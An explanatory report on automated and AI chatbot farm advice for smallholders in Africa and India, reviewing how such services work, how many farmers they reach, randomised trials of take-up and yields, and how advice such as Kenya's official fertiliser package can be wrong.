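# When farmers follow automated advice, and who bears the cost when it is wrong

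## How automated farm advice works and whom it reaches

Automated farm advice is guidance on crops, livestock, weather or prices that reaches a farmer by phone without a person writing each message. The simplest kind is a text message sent to everyone on a list. The newest, in use since about 2023, is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that writes text in response to a question. Governments, charities and companies offer both kinds, chiefly in Africa and South Asia, where few farmers meet an adviser in person. Most of the world's 570 million or more farms are family-run and smaller than two hectares, as Collis, Kinyua and colleagues note in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026). A family with that little land lives from one harvest to the next, so it can lose a season's food and income if it plants at the wrong time.

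### Extension and the shortage of agents

Extension services bring farming knowledge to farmers. Traditionally, an extension agent, usually a government employee, visits villages and passes on what research stations have learned. More than 100 countries have such services. The American one dates from 1914 and places agents near most of the country's 3,000 counties, according to *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026).

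India and Kenya have far fewer agents than they need. Pethe estimates that India has about one agent for every 1,150 farmers and Kenya about one for every 5,000. Collis and colleagues, citing sources from 2019 and 2012, say only that India has fewer than one per 750 and Kenya fewer than one per 1,000. The Indian ratio also depends on who counts as a farmer. Pethe's 200,000 Indian agents would imply about 230 million farmers, roughly twice the 110 million landowning farmers in *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), a page from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. The larger figure presumably includes people who work land they do not own.

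Government farm agents reach about 10% of Indian farm households. Pethe reports that large farmers are 22 times as likely to see an agent as farmers with less than a hectare. Women and people in remote areas also get less advice.

Input dealers, the shops that sell seed, fertiliser and pesticide, fill part of the gap. They have a conflict of interest, since a dealer earns nothing by telling a customer that the insects on her maize will do no harm. This matters when judging any automated service, because the farmer's realistic alternative is often a dealer's advice or none at all.

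Much of the official enthusiasm for automated advice comes from its low cost. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* puts the cost of extension at around $5 per farmer a year. It gives two figures for AI-assisted extension, under $1 in one paragraph and about $1.50 in another. At either cost, a ministry could reach several times as many people for the same money.

### Four forms of advice

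Broadcast text messages give everyone on a list or in a district the same advice. They work on any phone and cost little, but recipients must be able to read them, and they cannot account for an individual farmer's soil. They still have the widest reach of any form of automated advice. In 2025, India texted forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states, according to the government's Press Information Bureau.

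Farmers can use recorded voice calls without needing to read. In the usual set-up, called interactive voice response, the farmer hears a recording and presses keys to choose a topic. Everyone who presses the same keys hears the same recording, which has to be short enough to follow by ear. Collis and colleagues found phone lines indispensable for reaching women and older farmers, who are less likely to own a smartphone or be comfortable using one.

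A third group of services makes recommendations for individual fields. Virtual Agronomist, from the organisation iSDA, uses soil-fertility data to produce a fertiliser plan for a single plot. Farmers have used it through WhatsApp on more than 350,000 plots in seven African countries, according to the World Bank. The Indian state of Kerala is building an app, KATHIR, that combines satellite images with local weather. Farmers will be able to upload a photograph of a damaged plant and receive a likely diagnosis, according to *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026), published by the World Bank, which supports the project. Neighbours can get different advice from such an app, but an error in the soil map of their valley can make the advice bad for both.

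AI chatbots are the fourth form. Farmers ask questions in their own words, by voice or text, and the software composes an answer. One example is MahaVISTAAR, launched by the state of Maharashtra, which has more than 3 million downloads. It searches material from research institutes and India's Department of Agriculture, then gives a short answer for the farmer's district and cites the source.

The boundaries between these forms are loose. Virtual Agronomist reaches farmers through a messaging app, and some chatbots answer an ordinary phone line.

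### One question through a chatbot

Collis and colleagues describe five chatbots that teams built for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar under the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), which the Gates Foundation funded and GIZ, the German development agency, ran. They explain the chatbots' shared design through the example of an imaginary bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, who calls the service when the rains are late and asks in Swahili when she should plant.

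1. A speech-recognition model turns the recording into Swahili text.
2. A translation model turns the Swahili into English, because the part of the system that composes answers works mostly in English.
3. A sorting program classes the question as one about beans that needs weather data, and requests a forecast from an outside provider. Other questions might call for soil maps or market prices.
4. The language model takes the question and the forecast and finds relevant passages in a collection of documents, here Kenyan planting calendars and advice for beans.
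5. The model writes an answer from the forecast and those passages.
6. A translation model puts the answer into Swahili.
7. A speech model reads it aloud, and the farmer hears it five to eight seconds after she asked.

Steps 4 and 5 together are called retrieval-augmented generation. The model retrieves text from a chosen collection before it writes, instead of relying only on its training. Operators like the method because they control the collection.

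Errors can enter at every step, and an early error carries through to the rest. Collis and colleagues give two examples from Hindi. When a farmer said "mushroom" with a Hindi pronunciation, the software transcribed it as a similar-sounding Hindi word and translated that word correctly, which turned the question into one about mosquitoes. Two of the best translation systems also translated some spellings of the Hindi word for paddy as "money". Hindi has plenty of data, but the teams had much more trouble with Gikuyu in Kenya and Bhojpuri in Bihar, often too much to offer a service at all. The work ended in early 2025, and the situation may have improved since.

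A caller who asks about mushrooms and hears about mosquitoes knows that something has gone wrong, but errors in the later steps can be harder to notice. If the forecast is wrong, a planting date correctly worked out from it will be wrong too. The search may return a passage about another region or from an outdated manual. Most teams loaded between a few dozen and more than a hundred sources, which qualified staff had to check by hand. Even with the right passage, the model can write something the passage does not support, which engineers call hallucination. Collis and colleagues warn that retrieval "is not a full safety mechanism".

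The question can also leave out too much. The Embu farmer mentions neither her bean variety nor whether she can irrigate. An agent standing in her field would ask or look. Collis and colleagues list asking the user for missing information among the things language models still needed to do better.

These errors differ in how many people they affect. A misheard word harms one caller, while an outdated planting calendar affects everyone in the county who asks about beans. Separate services can also share software. The company Gooey.ai, for example, supplied software to both FarmerChat and a Kenyan WhatsApp service in the same programme.

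Even an accurate answer may be no use to a farmer. Pethe imagines a Kenyan farmer who photographs her maize, learns correctly that fall armyworm is eating it, and cannot afford the spray the app recommends.

### How many people the main services reach

Four services come up repeatedly in discussions of scale, and their names are easy to confuse.

Bharat-VISTAAR, the Indian government's AI platform for farm advice, opened in February 2026 in Hindi and English. It combines crop guidance from the Indian Council of Agricultural Research with official forecasts, market prices and details of government schemes. Farmers can use an app or website, or dial 155261 from any phone to speak to a voice assistant named Bharati, according to Free Press Journal's *Bharat VISTAAR Agriculture AI Tool Launched in India*. The Press Information Bureau's *The New Era of Indian Agriculture and Allied Sectors* (2026)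 has the newest official count.

FarmerChat belongs to Digital Green, a non-profit that had earlier spread farming techniques through village videos. The service began on the messaging app Telegram and later moved to its own Android app. Many of its users are extension agents, who pass the answers on to farmers.

Kisan e-Mitra is also a voice chatbot, but it answers questions about PM-KISAN, the scheme through which the Indian government pays cash into farmers' bank accounts, and does not advise on crops. *Outcome of Digital Agriculture Initiatives* (2026), a written reply to parliament from the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare, reports that the chatbot receives over 8,000 questions a day. TelecomTalk gives the number of farmers who ask them.

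An older platform, Kisan Sarathi, dates from 2021 and instead routes farmers' questions to human experts, including 4,767 government scientists. The Press Information Bureau's *The Kisan Sarathi Platform* (2026) calls it India's largest integrated digital farm-advice platform.

| Service | Subject | Who or what answers | Users | Questions handled | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bharat-VISTAAR | Crops, weather, prices, schemes | AI | Over 300,000 farmers | Over 7.2 million | Press Information Bureau, July 2026 |
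| FarmerChat | 40 crops, five countries | AI | 460,000 farmers and extension workers | – | World Bank |
| Kisan e-Mitra | PM-KISAN payments | AI | Over 5.3 million farmers | Over 9.5 million | Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare, February 2026; users from TelecomTalk |
| Kisan Sarathi | Crops, livestock, fisheries, schemes | Human experts | 29.5 million registered farmers | 1.92 million | Press Information Bureau, June 2026 |

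Kisan Sarathi's figure in the user column seems to reflect how many farmers have registered more than how many regularly ask for advice. In almost five years, the service has received one question for every fifteen registered farmers. About 28.9 million of those farmers signed up while visiting a government farm science centre, and only 21,517 did so through the mobile app.

Bharat-VISTAAR's figures, by contrast, give an oddly high average of about 24 questions per farmer in roughly five months. Either a small group of people uses it heavily, or the counts of questions and farmers cover different users. NITI Aayog's headline claim of "140M+ farmers connected" cannot be a count of users, because it exceeds the think tank's own total of landowning farmers. Bharat-VISTAAR has served 300,000 people, fewer than one in 300 of that total.

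AI chatbots that give crop advice still reach far fewer farmers than one-way broadcasts do. India's AI-based weather and monsoon advisories had reached about 52.8 million farmers by August 2026, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026) (a crore is ten million). For now, an error that affects tens of millions of Indian farmers at once would most likely come from a text message rather than a chatbot.

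These counts don't measure whether the advice helped. In February, members of parliament asked the agriculture ministry whether it had evaluated its digital programmes and their effect on incomes. The ministry answered "Yes" and then supplied mostly coverage figures. In August a minister told the upper house that the government had made no specific assessment of what its AI tools had achieved.

### The parties

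If the Embu farmer plants on the advised date and the rain does not come, she loses her seed and perhaps the season. The labourers she would have hired to weed and harvest also lose wages, although they never heard the advice.

The service operator is the organisation that runs the phone line and decides what goes into the document collection. It rarely makes all of its own software. Model developers supply the speech, translation and language models, and they may know nothing about Embu. The same split appears in India, where the government runs Kisan e-Mitra, while Wadhwani AI's *AI grievance redressal for PM-Kisan beneficiaries nationwide* presents the chatbot as Wadhwani AI's own work. "Adviser" here means whatever issues the recommendation, together with the organisation that runs it.

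Farmers mostly do not pay for the service themselves. The Gates Foundation funded AIEP, and in India the funder is largely the government, which set aside about 5 billion rupees for digital agriculture in 2026–27. A government can fund a service, run it and supply its forecasts, while also making the rules for everyone else.

The input seller keeps the farmer's payment for the seed whether or not the beans come up. If she bought it on credit, she still has to repay the lender. Indian farmers owe about 10 trillion rupees on Kisan Credit Cards, the government-backed farm loan scheme, across 72.8 million accounts. Insurance may cover part of the loss if she has a policy that covers that kind of failure.

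### Deference and randomised trials

Deference means acting on advice without checking it against one's own knowledge or another source. The Embu farmer defers if she plants on a date just because the voice gave it to her. If she first feels the soil or asks a neighbour who has long farmed the same slope, she is not deferring, even if she plants on that date. Deference can be sensible when the adviser is usually right and checking is hard, but it is dangerous when the adviser is wrong in a way that a check would have caught.

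It is hard to find out whether advice changes anything, because some farmers would have done the same without it, and those who sign up for messages may be keener farmers to begin with. A randomised trial deals with both problems by choosing at random which farmers get the messages and comparing them with the rest. In a made-up example, if 40 of every 100 farmers who receive a message plant in the recommended week, and 35 of every 100 who don't receive it do the same, the message accounts for about five of the 40. Researchers often randomise whole villages instead of individuals because farmers talk to each other, and in interviews about the AIEP chatbots many said that they had passed the advice on. If it reaches the comparison group, the trial will understate the effect.

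Such a trial measures what farmers did. Farmers who checked the advice and farmers who followed it without checking planted in the same week, so the trial alone cannot distinguish them. To do that, researchers need cases in which the advice was wrong, or they have to ask farmers how they decided.

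## How many farmers act on the advice

Across six experiments in Kenya and Rwanda, text messages recommending a farm input led about two more farmers in every hundred to buy it. Surveys of chatbot users give far larger numbers. In one from Kenya, two-thirds of users said they had acted on the chatbot's advice. Chatbots may be more persuasive than texts, but the gap doesn't show this, because the experiments measured the increase in purchases, while the survey relied on users' own reports of acting on advice.

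### From receiving a message to acting because of it

To act on advice, a farmer has to receive it, understand it, decide to follow it and then do so. Even then, the advice has changed what she does only if she would have done something else without it. Farmers drop out at every step, so a study that measures an early step will usually report a higher figure than one that measures a later one.

Much of the advice sent to farmers never reaches them. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) covers four text-message trials in which between 54% and 92% of the farmers on the mailing list, depending on the trial, said they had received farming advice by text. Wrong numbers, weak signal and forgetfulness could explain the rest. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with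 recorded calls from Ama Krushi, a public advice service in the Indian state of Odisha. Rice farmers picked up 55% of the calls and heard 52% of the content of those they picked up, so they heard less than a third of what the service sent.

Some farmers do not understand the advice they receive. Collis and colleagues report that 33% of surveyed users of the AIEP chatbots in Kenya and Bihar said the information was not easy to understand, and that farmers with less schooling had more trouble. Others understand the advice but do not act on it. The East African text messages raised the share of farmers who knew that lime treats acid soil by 8 percentage points, but raised purchases by only about 2.

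In *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*, the survey company 60 Decibels reports on its interviews with Kenyan users of FarmerChat, Digital Green's chatbot. Those who had not yet applied the chatbot's advice said they planned to. Some of them presumably did, but stated intentions are hard to check.

The most important question in judging a service is whether farmers act because of its advice. Interviewers cannot observe this, so measuring it requires a trial with a comparison group.

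### Six text-message experiments

Fabregas and colleagues combined the results of six randomised trials that ran between 2015 and 2019 with more than 128,000 maize farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. KALRO, Kenya's public agricultural research agency, designed some of the messages. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, designed others with Precision Development (PxD), a non-profit that supports phone-based advice services. The rest came from One Acre Fund, which sells farm inputs on credit and trains the farmers who buy them. All six programmes recommended agricultural lime, a cheap material that makes soil less acidic, and four also recommended particular fertilisers. At the start, only 7% to 12% of the Kenyan farmers had ever used lime.

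The researchers relied mainly on purchase records. One Acre Fund knew which of its clients had ordered lime. The researchers gave the other farmers discount coupons, whether or not they received texts, and counted the coupons that local shops redeemed. This made the trials more expensive, but it avoided asking farmers whether they had followed advice they had just received.

In four of the trials, researchers also surveyed farmers, and the texts about lime looked more effective in the survey answers than in the purchase records. In one trial, farmers who claimed to have used lime but had redeemed no coupon were more likely than others to be unable to name the shop. Of those who did name one, 17% chose a shop that had not stocked lime at the time, against 9% of the others. Some of them probably said they had used lime to be polite. Purchase records, on the other hand, undercount use because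 they miss whatever farmers buy elsewhere. In the KALRO trial, 81% of the comparison farmers said that they used fertiliser, while the records showed 41%. Fabregas and colleagues think that the true effect on lime use lies somewhere between the two measures, and they prefer the lower one.

The combined estimate is an odds ratio of 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 1.29. The odds ratio is 1.19 for lime alone and 1.27 for fertiliser. These estimates include everyone on the mailing list, even farmers who never saw a message.

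### What an odds ratio of 1.22 means

The odds of an action are the share of people who do it divided by the share who don't. If 10% of farmers would buy lime without any message, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.111. Multiplying by 1.22 gives 0.1356. Dividing the new odds by one plus themselves turns them back into a share: 0.1356 / 1.1356 is 11.9%. In this example, the texts would lead about two more farmers in a hundred to buy lime.

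The same ratio gives different gains from different starting points:

| Share who would act without the texts | Share who act with them | Extra farmers per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 4.1% | 0.7 |
| 10% | 11.9% | 1.9 |
| 30% | 34.3% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 55.0% | 5.0 |

The top row comes from a real trial, PxD's *Rwanda Agricultural Lime Trial 2018*. Among farmers who received no texts, 3.4% bought lime, and the texts raised that share by 0.7 percentage points.

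An odds ratio of 1.22 means roughly 22% more farmers acting only when very few would have acted anyway. If 30% would have acted anyway, the increase is about 14%. If 10% would have, an organisation that counted every buyer on its mailing list as a success would overstate its effect about sixfold.

The table is based on the assumption that the odds ratio stays the same whatever the starting point. The six programmes give this some support, because their effects differed by more than chance would explain when measured in percentage points but not when measured as odds ratios. However, the authors acknowledge that six trials are too few to settle the matter.

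### Repetition, detail and forgetting

One Acre Fund randomly varied the number of texts it sent. On average, each additional text raised the odds of buying lime by 3% in one Kenyan trial and 5% in the Rwandan one. The gain came from sending at least two messages, and texts after the second had no detectable effect.

More detailed texts did not help. Two of the trials compared a plain message about lime with one that gave local soil acidity and the amount to apply. In one, farmers who got the detailed version learned more about lime but were no more likely to buy it. Different wordings, such as appeals to urgency or comparisons with other farmers, also made little difference. A phone call from a field officer made farmers more aware of lime but no more likely to order it. When farmers had to request the call, only 13% did.

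The effect faded quickly. Farmers who received texts in one season were hardly more likely than the comparison group to follow the advice in the next, with an odds ratio for lime of 1.06 and an interval that includes no effect. Farmers who received texts again kept buying lime (odds ratio 1.29). The messages worked about as well on farmers who already knew about lime as on those who had never heard of it. Fabregas and colleagues conclude that the texts worked partly as reminders, bringing the decision to mind when the farmer had to make it.

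A text service can be well worth running even if it persuades very few farmers, because texts are cheap. Three texts at one cent each cost three cents per farmer, so if two farmers in a hundred respond, the organisation pays about $1.50 for each one who tries lime. Farmer field days in western Kenya, where people could see test plots, raised lime purchases by about 4 percentage points but cost $9 per farmer who came.

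### Trials that measured the harvest

Other researchers have measured yields, which are closer to what farmers care about, but effects on yields are much harder to detect. If texts persuade two extra farmers in a hundred to use an input that raises their harvest by a fifth, the average harvest rises by 0.4%, which is much smaller than the variation caused by ordinary differences in rain and soil.

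So a large effect of texts on yields should be surprising, but one well-known trial reported one. In *Harnessing ICT to Increase Agricultural Production*, Casaburi, Kremer and colleagues (2013) worked with Mumias Sugar, a Kenyan company that supplies small growers with inputs on credit and buys their cane. The company sent reminders timed to the age of the crop, such as a text that twelve weeks had passed since planting and the plot probably needed weeding. The researchers randomly chose in which of 354 fields growers would be offered the texts, and took yields for the 2,327 plots in those fields from company records.

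Plots whose growers were offered the texts yielded 8% more. Only 65.7% of these growers signed up, mostly because the others did not come to the sign-up meeting. If the texts did nothing for growers who never received them, the gain for those who did works out at 11.5%. The paper's abstract gives only the 11.5%, but the 8% would be more useful to a company deciding whether to offer the texts.

Then the team repeated the trial on 8,081 plots. The texts had no statistically significant effect on yields, and Casaburi and Kremer, in *Management Information Systems and Firm Performance*, could not yet explain why. Growers had registered a phone number for only 3,768 of the plots, so the trial had less statistical power than its size suggests. The first result may have been partly luck, or there may have been less for the texts to improve the second time. *Harnessing ICT to Increase Agricultural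 Production* (Casaburi, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2019) reports both results, and its opening sentence still gives the 11.5% from the first trial. Anyone who quotes that figure should also quote the follow-up result.

Cole and Fernando (2020), in *‘Mobile’ising Agricultural Advice*, followed 1,200 cotton-growing households in 40 villages of Gujarat from 2011 to 2013. They gave 800 of them, chosen by lottery, free access to Avaaj Otalo, a phone service that sent a weekly recorded message and let farmers record questions for agronomists to answer. Half of the 800 also received one training session a year, in case farmers did not trust a purely digital service, but the session made little difference to the results.

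Nearly 90% of the farmers called the service at least once, 40% asked a question, and the average household spent about seven hours on it over two years. Households with access were 66 percentage points more likely to say that they used phone-based information in their farming decisions. Their purchases changed much less. About 6 percentage points more of them chose a cotton seed that the service recommended. They scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on an index of recommended cotton practices, roughly enough to move a typical farmer from the 50th to the 55th percentile. The researchers examined many outcomes, some of which will look significant by chance, and after they adjusted for this, the changes in input use were no longer statistically significant.

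Households with access also spent about 1,850 rupees more on inputs, around 8% of the comparison group's initial spending, and Cole and Fernando found no systematic gain in yields or profits. *‘Mobile’izing Agricultural Advice*, their 2016 working paper on the same service, had reported yield gains of 28% in cumin, and of 8.6% in cotton for farmers who received reminders. The published article did not present either figure as a finding.

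The Odisha trial is the most relevant to today's large services, because Ama Krushi now reaches more than 6 million farmers. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues recruited 13,675 rice farmers and invited a random half to register. In follow-up surveys of those who joined the trial in 2021, farmers with access scored 0.05 to 0.1 standard deviations higher on indices of knowledge and recommended practices. Their harvests were 4.12% larger, and their yields per unit of land were 1.74% higher. In areas with too little rain, they were 21% less likely to lose more than half of their rice. Where rivers flooded early in the season, the advice made no difference.

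Satellite estimates for all 13,675 farmers show a gain in the first year and none in the second. The researchers suspect this is because the satellite method used plot boundaries from the start of the trial, and farmers change how much land they plant. Two of the four authors work for PxD, which developed the service, and a third sits on its board. The effects are modest enough to be believable, but also small enough for a measurement problem to matter.

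### Fertiliser plans for a single field

In Nigeria and Ethiopia, researchers have tested whether farmers respond better to advice worked out for their own fields.

The clearest results come from rice farmers in Kano, northern Nigeria. RiceAdvice, an app from the research centre AfricaRice, asks about 20 questions about a field, including the variety, the usual yield and the price of fertiliser. The farmer and an extension agent choose a target harvest that the farmer can afford to aim for, and the app works out which fertilisers to apply, when and how much. In a trial in 2016 and 2017, 700 households in 35 villages took part, and AfricaRice's *RiceAdvice* gives the results:

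- In 17 villages, farmers received the government's standard recommendation.
- In 13 villages, they received the app's plan. Their yields were 7% higher than in the villages with the standard advice, and their profits 10% higher.
- In 5 villages, they received the plan and all the fertiliser it called for, free. Yields were 20% higher and profits 23% higher, after the researchers subtracted the cost of the fertiliser.

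An extension agent visited every farm two to four times a season in all 35 villages, so the gains from the plan alone come from what the agent said rather than from the visits themselves. On average, farmers with the plan used about as much fertiliser as the others, but they applied some of it earlier and changed the mix. The full study, *One Size Fits All?* (Arouna, Michler and colleagues, 2021), concludes that personal advice could raise productivity without necessarily raising total fertiliser use. The 20% is a rough figure, because AfricaRice has an interest in its own app and five villages are not many.

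In *Site-Specific Agronomic Information and Technology Adoption*, Ayalew, Chamberlin and Newman (2020) tested site-specific recommendations with 738 maize farmers in Ethiopia. Farmers who received them closed the gap between the fertiliser they used and the amount recommended, and their productivity rose. Some farmers were also offered insurance against crop failure, but it had no further effect. Either fear of losing the crop was not holding them back, or they did not think the insurance would help.

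Similar studies in Nigeria have tested a tool that extension agents use to give maize farmers advice for each field. *Sustainable maize intensification through site-specific nutrient management advice* (Maertens, Oyinbo and colleagues) evaluated it in a three-year randomised trial with 792 farmers. *Digital Extension, Price Risk, and Farm Performance* (Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues) compared field-specific recommendations with and without information on how much returns might vary. The economics site VoxDev gives the main result in the title of its summary, *Customised information improves agricultural extension uptake in Nigeria*.

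More specific advice made no difference in the text-message trials, but those texts gave soil data for an area, which many farmers may not have recognised as their own soil. The rice farmers in Kano helped set the target themselves, and an agent explained the plan in person. This difference may explain why the findings seem to contradict each other. The Kano result does not show what would happen if the same plan arrived by text, or that a chatbot's personal answer would work like an agent's.

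### What chatbot users report

60 Decibels, in partnership with Digital Green, surveyed 450 Kenyan users of FarmerChat. Of these, 99% called its recommendations trustworthy, and 83% had never used a service like it.

The interviewers used a better method than most surveys to find out what users had done. Digital Green supplied each farmer's last three questions and the chatbot's answers, but the interviewers saw only the questions, so they could not prompt farmers with the advice. They asked whether the farmer remembered asking and what she had then done, and 60 Decibels later compared her account with the chatbot's answer. Almost everyone (96%) remembered at least one question, and 66% reported acting on the response. Of those who acted, 80% described something that matched the advice fully or in part. About 53% of users (66% × 80%) therefore did something at least partly in line with the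 chatbot's advice.

These survey results are evidence that farmers remember and use the answers, but they don't show how many would have done the same thing without them. Farmers tend to ask about a pest when they have found it on their crop and mean to deal with it. If 50 of every 100 users would have dealt with it in the recommended way anyway, the chatbot changed what three users in every 100 did. If 20 would have, it changed what 33 did. The survey results would be the same in both cases.

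Users are also an unusual group because they own a suitable phone and chose to install the app. Those who tried it once and gave up may be missing from the sample, and those who stayed have reason to like it, so satisfaction is almost certain to be high even if the advice is poor. The survey could also undercount farmers who follow the advice. If the chatbot persuades a farmer that her maize doesn't need spraying, she follows the advice by doing nothing, and she may not think to report that as an action.

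60 Decibels also surveyed more than 800 farmers who had used the AIEP chatbots. They were very satisfied. On a standard scale of whether users would recommend a service, the chatbots scored 60, against an average of 46 for digital farm services worldwide. But 30% of the respondents had a degree from a university, polytechnic or similar institution, which is far from typical of small farmers. Half of the respondents who had not applied the advice said they could not get the inputs or could not afford them.

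### The chatbot trials now running

Researchers have started the trials that could settle the question. In *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, Abate (2025) registered a trial of FarmerChat with 3,000 farmers in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. In half of the villages, the team installs the app on farmers' phones and shows them how to ask good questions. In half of the villages that get this help and half of those that don't, farmers watch a short video about a local farmer, meant to raise their ambitions. The trial covers two farming seasons and ends in March 2027.

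A trial in 317 villages of Ethiopia's Oromia region, with about 2,600 households, runs until January 2028 (Abate and colleagues, 2026, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*). The trial has three groups of villages. In one, the government's extension agents learn to use FarmerChat. In another, they learn to use it and introduce it to farmers. The third group gets neither the training nor the introduction. The trial should help to show whether a chatbot does more good when farmers use it or when the people who advise them do.

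Neither trial has published results, and the Ethiopian one may not be able to detect a small effect. According to its registration, it can detect a rise of about 3.5 points in the use of chemical fertiliser, from a base of 45%, and of 1.3 points in the use of improved seed, from a base of 6%. An effect as large as that of the East African texts would be about 5 points for fertiliser and 1.2 for seed. If the chatbot were as persuasive as the texts, the trial could therefore detect its effect on fertiliser but miss its effect on seed. The registration also gives the fertiliser threshold as 0.17 standard deviations, which by the usual formula would be about 8.5 points. If 8.5 is correct, the trial could miss the fertiliser effect too, and a finding of "no significant effect" would not show that the chatbot did worse than texts.

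In both countries, farmers in the comparison villages can download FarmerChat themselves, so the trials will measure the effect of introducing people to the app, which may be smaller than the effect of using it.

A third registered trial, in northern Nigeria, will compare versions of AI advice. Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo (2026), in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*, plan to include 1,680 maize-growing households in 240 villages and test whether farmers make better decisions when the advice includes how uncertain the return on fertiliser is.

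### What raises take-up

Whether farmers can afford the recommended step matters a great deal. The Kano villages with free fertiliser gained almost three times as much yield as those with advice alone, and lack of inputs or money was the most common obstacle in the AIEP survey. The Ethiopian result qualifies this, because insurance pays out after a loss and does not help a farmer who has no cash at planting time.

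People can be far more persuasive than messages when they have an incentive. When One Acre Fund paid its field officers 50 cents for each farmer who bought lime, purchases rose by 13 percentage points, more than six times the average effect of the texts. But the officers had the same incentive as the input dealers whose advice farmers have reason to doubt, though in this case most of the soils needed lime.

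Timing and repetition help a little. It is less clear which farmers respond most. In the first sugar-cane trial, the gains came mainly from growers who had no recent training and little contact with company staff. Fabregas and colleagues found no similar patterns by age, sex, schooling, farm size or previous knowledge.

### Does low take-up limit the harm?

Low take-up may limit the harm from wrong advice, but I would not rely on it. If two farmers in a hundred act because of a correct message, a wrong one might also mislead about two in a hundred, so low take-up would reduce the damage and the benefit by the same proportion.

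All of these trials tested advice that the organisers believed to be good, so they don't show how many farmers follow bad advice. Farmers may spot some bad advice and ignore it, in which case the harm would be smaller than the two in a hundred suggests. But cost seems to be the main obstacle to following good advice, and bad advice is often cheap to follow. A farmer needs money to buy lime, but she can skip a spraying or plant a week early for free, so more farmers could follow mistaken advice of this kind than any of the figures above suggest. Weather forecasts often call for free changes like these, but how farmers respond to forecasts is a separate question.

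Averages can also hide a few farmers who follow nearly all the advice. In Gujarat, a tenth of the users accounted for 70% of the time farmers spent calling the service. If heavy users also rely on the advice most, a serious mistake would harm them much more than the average suggests. Even two in a hundred is a very large number of people on a national mailing list.

The lime programmes were safer for a different reason, which is that a mistake would have cost very little even if everyone had followed the advice. The programmes based their recommendations on soil tests for whole areas, and about one test in ten in those areas showed a pH above 6, where lime is less likely to be useful. Some farmers therefore got advice that did not suit their field. But PxD and its partner told farmers to try lime on a small part of their land first, and the texts increased spending on lime by less than a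 dollar per farmer.

Many organisations are now trying to remove the obstacles that keep take-up low. Collis and colleagues argue that chatbots need to be connected to services that help farmers get inputs and money. That would probably do more for harvests than improving the wording of the answers. But a farmer who now ignores a mistaken recommendation because she cannot afford it could then borrow the money and follow it.

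## What makes advice wrong, and how often it happens

A farmer who follows advice and then loses money will probably blame the adviser. She may be right, but a loss can follow advice for four different reasons:

- The advice was false. It gave the wrong chemical, dose or date, and would have misled anyone who asked the same question.
- The advice was right on average but wrong for her field.
- The advice was right for her field, but she could not carry it out, usually because she could not afford to.
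- The advice was sound, and then the rain failed or the price fell.

In the last case nobody made a mistake. Most tests of farm chatbots look for false advice, because testers can check a dose against an official document without knowing anything about the farmer. The best evidence on the other three cases comes from experiments with fertiliser and lime.

### A dose ten times too high

Farmers spray the insecticide imidacloprid against planthoppers, a rice pest. For one formulation, the recommended dose is 0.5 ml per litre of water. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) uses an answer that gives the dose as 5 ml per litre as an example of an error that a chatbot's testers need to catch. That dose could damage the crop and pollute the land around it. The wrong answer reads as well as the right one, so only a farmer who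 knew the product or checked the label would notice the error.

Advice can also become wrong over time. Singh and colleagues, who work for Digital Green, point out that pesticide approvals and pests' resistance to chemicals change within one to three years. A manual that was correct when the operator loaded it may later recommend a banned product.

### The official fertiliser package in Kenya

Farmers got bad advice long before AI. Around 2000, Kenya's agriculture ministry recommended that maize farmers use hybrid seed with fertiliser at planting and again when the plants were knee-high. On experimental farms, fertiliser and hybrid seed had raised yields by 40% to 100%. *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2008) tested whether the package was profitable on ordinary farms in Busia, a poor district of western Kenya.

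Over six growing seasons, field officers from a Dutch charity marked out three small adjacent plots on each farm. In the early trials, one plot got the ministry's full package, another got only the later dose of fertiliser, and the farmer worked the third as usual, without fertiliser or hybrid seed. The charity paid for the inputs, and the officers helped harvest the crop and weighed it. In later trials, farmers tried different amounts of the later dose, from a quarter of a teaspoon per planting hole to the officially recommended one teaspoon.

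The return is the value of the extra maize minus the cost of the inputs, as a percentage of that cost:

| Inputs on the plot | Average gain in yield | Average return over the season | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ teaspoon of fertiliser | 28% | 4.8% | −27.7% |
| ½ teaspoon | 48% | 36.0% | 23.9% |
| 1 teaspoon | 63% | −10.8% | −16.9% |
| Full official package | 91% | −38.9% | −49.4% |

The ministry was right that its package would raise yields. The harvest almost doubled, but the package still lost money because each 100 shillings of seed and fertiliser produced only about 61 shillings' worth of extra maize. Using half a teaspoon of fertiliser produced 136 shillings' worth for every 100 spent. Duflo and colleagues valued the maize at its price just before the next harvest, when it is most expensive, so a farmer who sold straight after the harvest would have done worse.

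The loss on the package is well established, although it rests on only 85 farms. The 36% return is less certain. Its margin of error runs from about 3% to 69%, and it probably overstates the true return because it is the best of four results. The quarter-teaspoon estimate is too imprecise to show whether that dose is profitable.

Duflo and colleagues conclude that the official recommendations did not suit many farmers in the region, though the package might be profitable for those who could add other inputs. The recommendations were wrong partly because they were based on evidence about yields, while farmers needed to know about profit. Many farmers in the area used much less fertiliser than the official amount. If an extension programme had counted them all as failing to follow advice, it would have included some whose dose was closer to the profitable one than the ministry's was.

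### Lime pays on some fields and not on others

*Liming agricultural soils in Western Kenya* (Hijbeek, van Loon and colleagues, 2021) combined 26 field experiments and found that on acid soil (a pH of 5), two tonnes of lime per hectare raised maize yields by an average of 57% in the first year. But when the cost of labour was included, lime was profitable only for farmers who also used fertiliser, and it took at least two years to pay for itself.

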